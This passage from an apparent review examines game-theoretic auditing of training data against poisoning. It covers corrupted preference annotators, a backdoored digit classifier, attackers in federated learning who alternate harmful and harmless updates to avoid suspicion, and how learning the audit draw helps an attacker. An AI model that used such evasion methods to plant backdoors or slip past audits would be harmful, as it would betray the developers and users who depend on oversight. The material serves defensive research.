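Kim and colleagues propose using these games to audit the human feedback used to train models. Developers often pay large numbers of people to judge which of two answers is better, and some of these annotators may be working for an attacker. In the proposed game, the attacker chooses which judgements to corrupt, and the developer commits in advance to a randomised policy for checking them. Because the attacker has to act before the developer trains on the data, the developer has a chance to find the bad judgements in time.

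The developer could compare several annotators' judgements on the same question or examine the examples that influence the model most, then relabel or discard any suspicious examples. Weaker language models could do some of this checking cheaply, although Kim and colleagues warn that they may miss subtle corruption. Annotators are unlikely to know the whole policy, but they may notice whose work gets rechecked. The researchers therefore cautiously assume that an attacker knows the probabilities, and they expect a policy that works against such an attacker to work against less informed ones too.

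They also suggest dividing reviewers among subjects such as medicine, law and coding when testing a finished model, and deciding which model should handle each task.

The paper proposes a research agenda. It contains no experiment, calculated audit policy or comparison with a simpler rule, such as rechecking a random 5% of judgements. Its evidence that the approach works comes from patrols in places such as airports, which have a short list of locations to guard. To set the payoffs for training data, a developer would have to estimate how much each corrupted example changes the model. Kim and colleagues call this a key challenge, particularly when annotators collude or the data change over time.

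### Measuring the payoffs

One way to get payoffs without guessing is to train models and measure the results. In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) did this for backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The attacker adds a faint pattern to some training images of one digit. Later, he adds it to images of other digits so that the network mistakes them for that one. The defender filters incoming images, which weakens the pattern but can also damage clean images.

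In the first of three games, the attacker chooses the strength of the pattern, in training and in use, and the defender chooses the strength of the filter. In the second, the attacker also chooses how many images to poison. In the third, the defender also chooses what share of incoming images to filter. The attacker's score is the attack's success rate, or zero if the network is too inaccurate for the defender to use (90% accuracy or less in the experiments). The defender's score is the negative of the attacker's.

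The researchers trained a small network for each combination of choices and calculated the equilibrium from the results. In the first game, with half of the target digit's training images poisoned, the attacker used a very faint pattern 91% of the time and a strong one otherwise. The defender used a weak filter 72% of the time and a much stronger one the rest of the time. The attack's success rate was about 11%, but this seems to include images that really show the target digit, which make up about a tenth of the test set. The backdoor therefore probably had very little effect.

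In other cases, the defender's best choice was a filter so strong that accuracy fell below 90%. This scores as a complete success for her because the attacker gets nothing, even though she no longer has a usable network. A developer who used this scoring for audits would have no reason to avoid false alarms. Kallas and colleagues conclude from the three games that neither side should always use its full strength.

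The defender in these games filters inputs and never audits the network, so the results don't show how to divide audits. The method can still help a developer that plants harmless backdoors to test its audits. The developer could insert them through each of its pipelines in turn, using small test models, and compare how well the backdoors work. These comparisons might not hold for its full-sized model.

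### Weighting sources by their record

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) studies *federated learning*, in which separate organisations, called clients, train a shared model on private data that no one else can inspect. Each client sends only its updated model to a central server, which combines the updates. An attacker who controls some of the clients can avoid suspicion by sending harmful updates in some rounds of training and harmless ones in others.

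In each round, the attacker chooses how far to corrupt his clients' updates, and the server sets each client's weight in the combined model to keep error low on a trusted set of test images. The attacker wants a high error, but he is penalized when the server reduces his clients' weight. Neither has access to the other's choices. To estimate which clients are compromised, the server checks whether each client's version does better than the previous shared model and averages the results over five rounds.

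The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients, of which the attacker controlled between one and nine. On handwritten digits, the method kept its accuracy above 99% with up to seven compromised clients. With nine, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Two standard defences, which combine the updates using medians or trimmed averages, had already dropped to that level with five. On a harder set of small colour photographs, every method lost accuracy as the attacker gained clients. Twarakavi and Nadendla report in one passage that their method was the most accurate throughout, but in another that a rival method, FLTrust, did better when most clients were compromised.

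The server in this game can run a simple check on every client in every round, so it doesn't have to choose which ones to audit. But the experiments covered only attacks that make the model worse in general. Twarakavi and Nadendla leave backdoors to future work, and their check would probably miss a backdoor, since a client could plant one and still improve the model's score on ordinary images. The server also needs test data it can trust, which a developer worried about its suppliers may not have.

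### If the numbers are wrong

The main objection to all these games is that they require numbers the owner has to guess. For example, the 2015 analysis assumes both sides know the value of every node, the cost of every move and each other's budgets.

Suppose the developer in the two-pipeline example believes the values are 9 and 3, but the true values are different. The table shows how much the wrong guess matters by comparing the attacker's expected gain under three policies with his expected gain under the best policy for the true values.

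| True values | Audits split 75% to 25% | Audits split equally | Always the first pipeline | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 18 and 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 | 2.57 |
| 9 and 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 3 and 9 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 |

The developer can rely more on the conclusion that the first pipeline should get more audits than the second than on the exact probabilities. If the first pipeline is worth 18, she would do better to audit it every time than to keep to her 75%. But the 75% split beats an equal one whenever the first pipeline is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the second. If she can't tell which is worth more, she should split the audits equally, which never leaves the attacker more than half of the larger value.

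The best policy depends on the test's sensitivity, q. If q is 0.9 for both pipelines, the best split is about 81% to 19%, close to the original. If q is 0.5, the attacker can expect 4.5 from the first pipeline even when she audits it every month, which is more than the 3 he could get from the second, so she should use every audit on the first instead of randomising. The same is true whenever q is below two thirds. If her test can't detect the backdoors an attacker would plant in the first pipeline, he gets 9 however she divides the audits.

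Keeping the draw secret helps the auditor. If the attacker finds out each month which pipeline she will audit, he attacks the other one. With the 75% split and values of 9 and 3, this raises his average gain from 2.25 to 4.5. The size of this advantage depends on the values and the strength of the test, but knowing the draw can't hurt him, because he can ignore it.

Whether the attacker needs one pipeline or both matters more than any of the values. If he needs both, a perfect audit of either one stops him, so the developer can audit the same pipeline every month without keeping her choice secret. If her tests are imperfect, she should audit the pipeline where her test is more sensitive, even if her estimates of the values are completely wrong. She can test whether he needs both by planting a harmless backdoor through one pipeline of a test model and seeing whether it works without the other.
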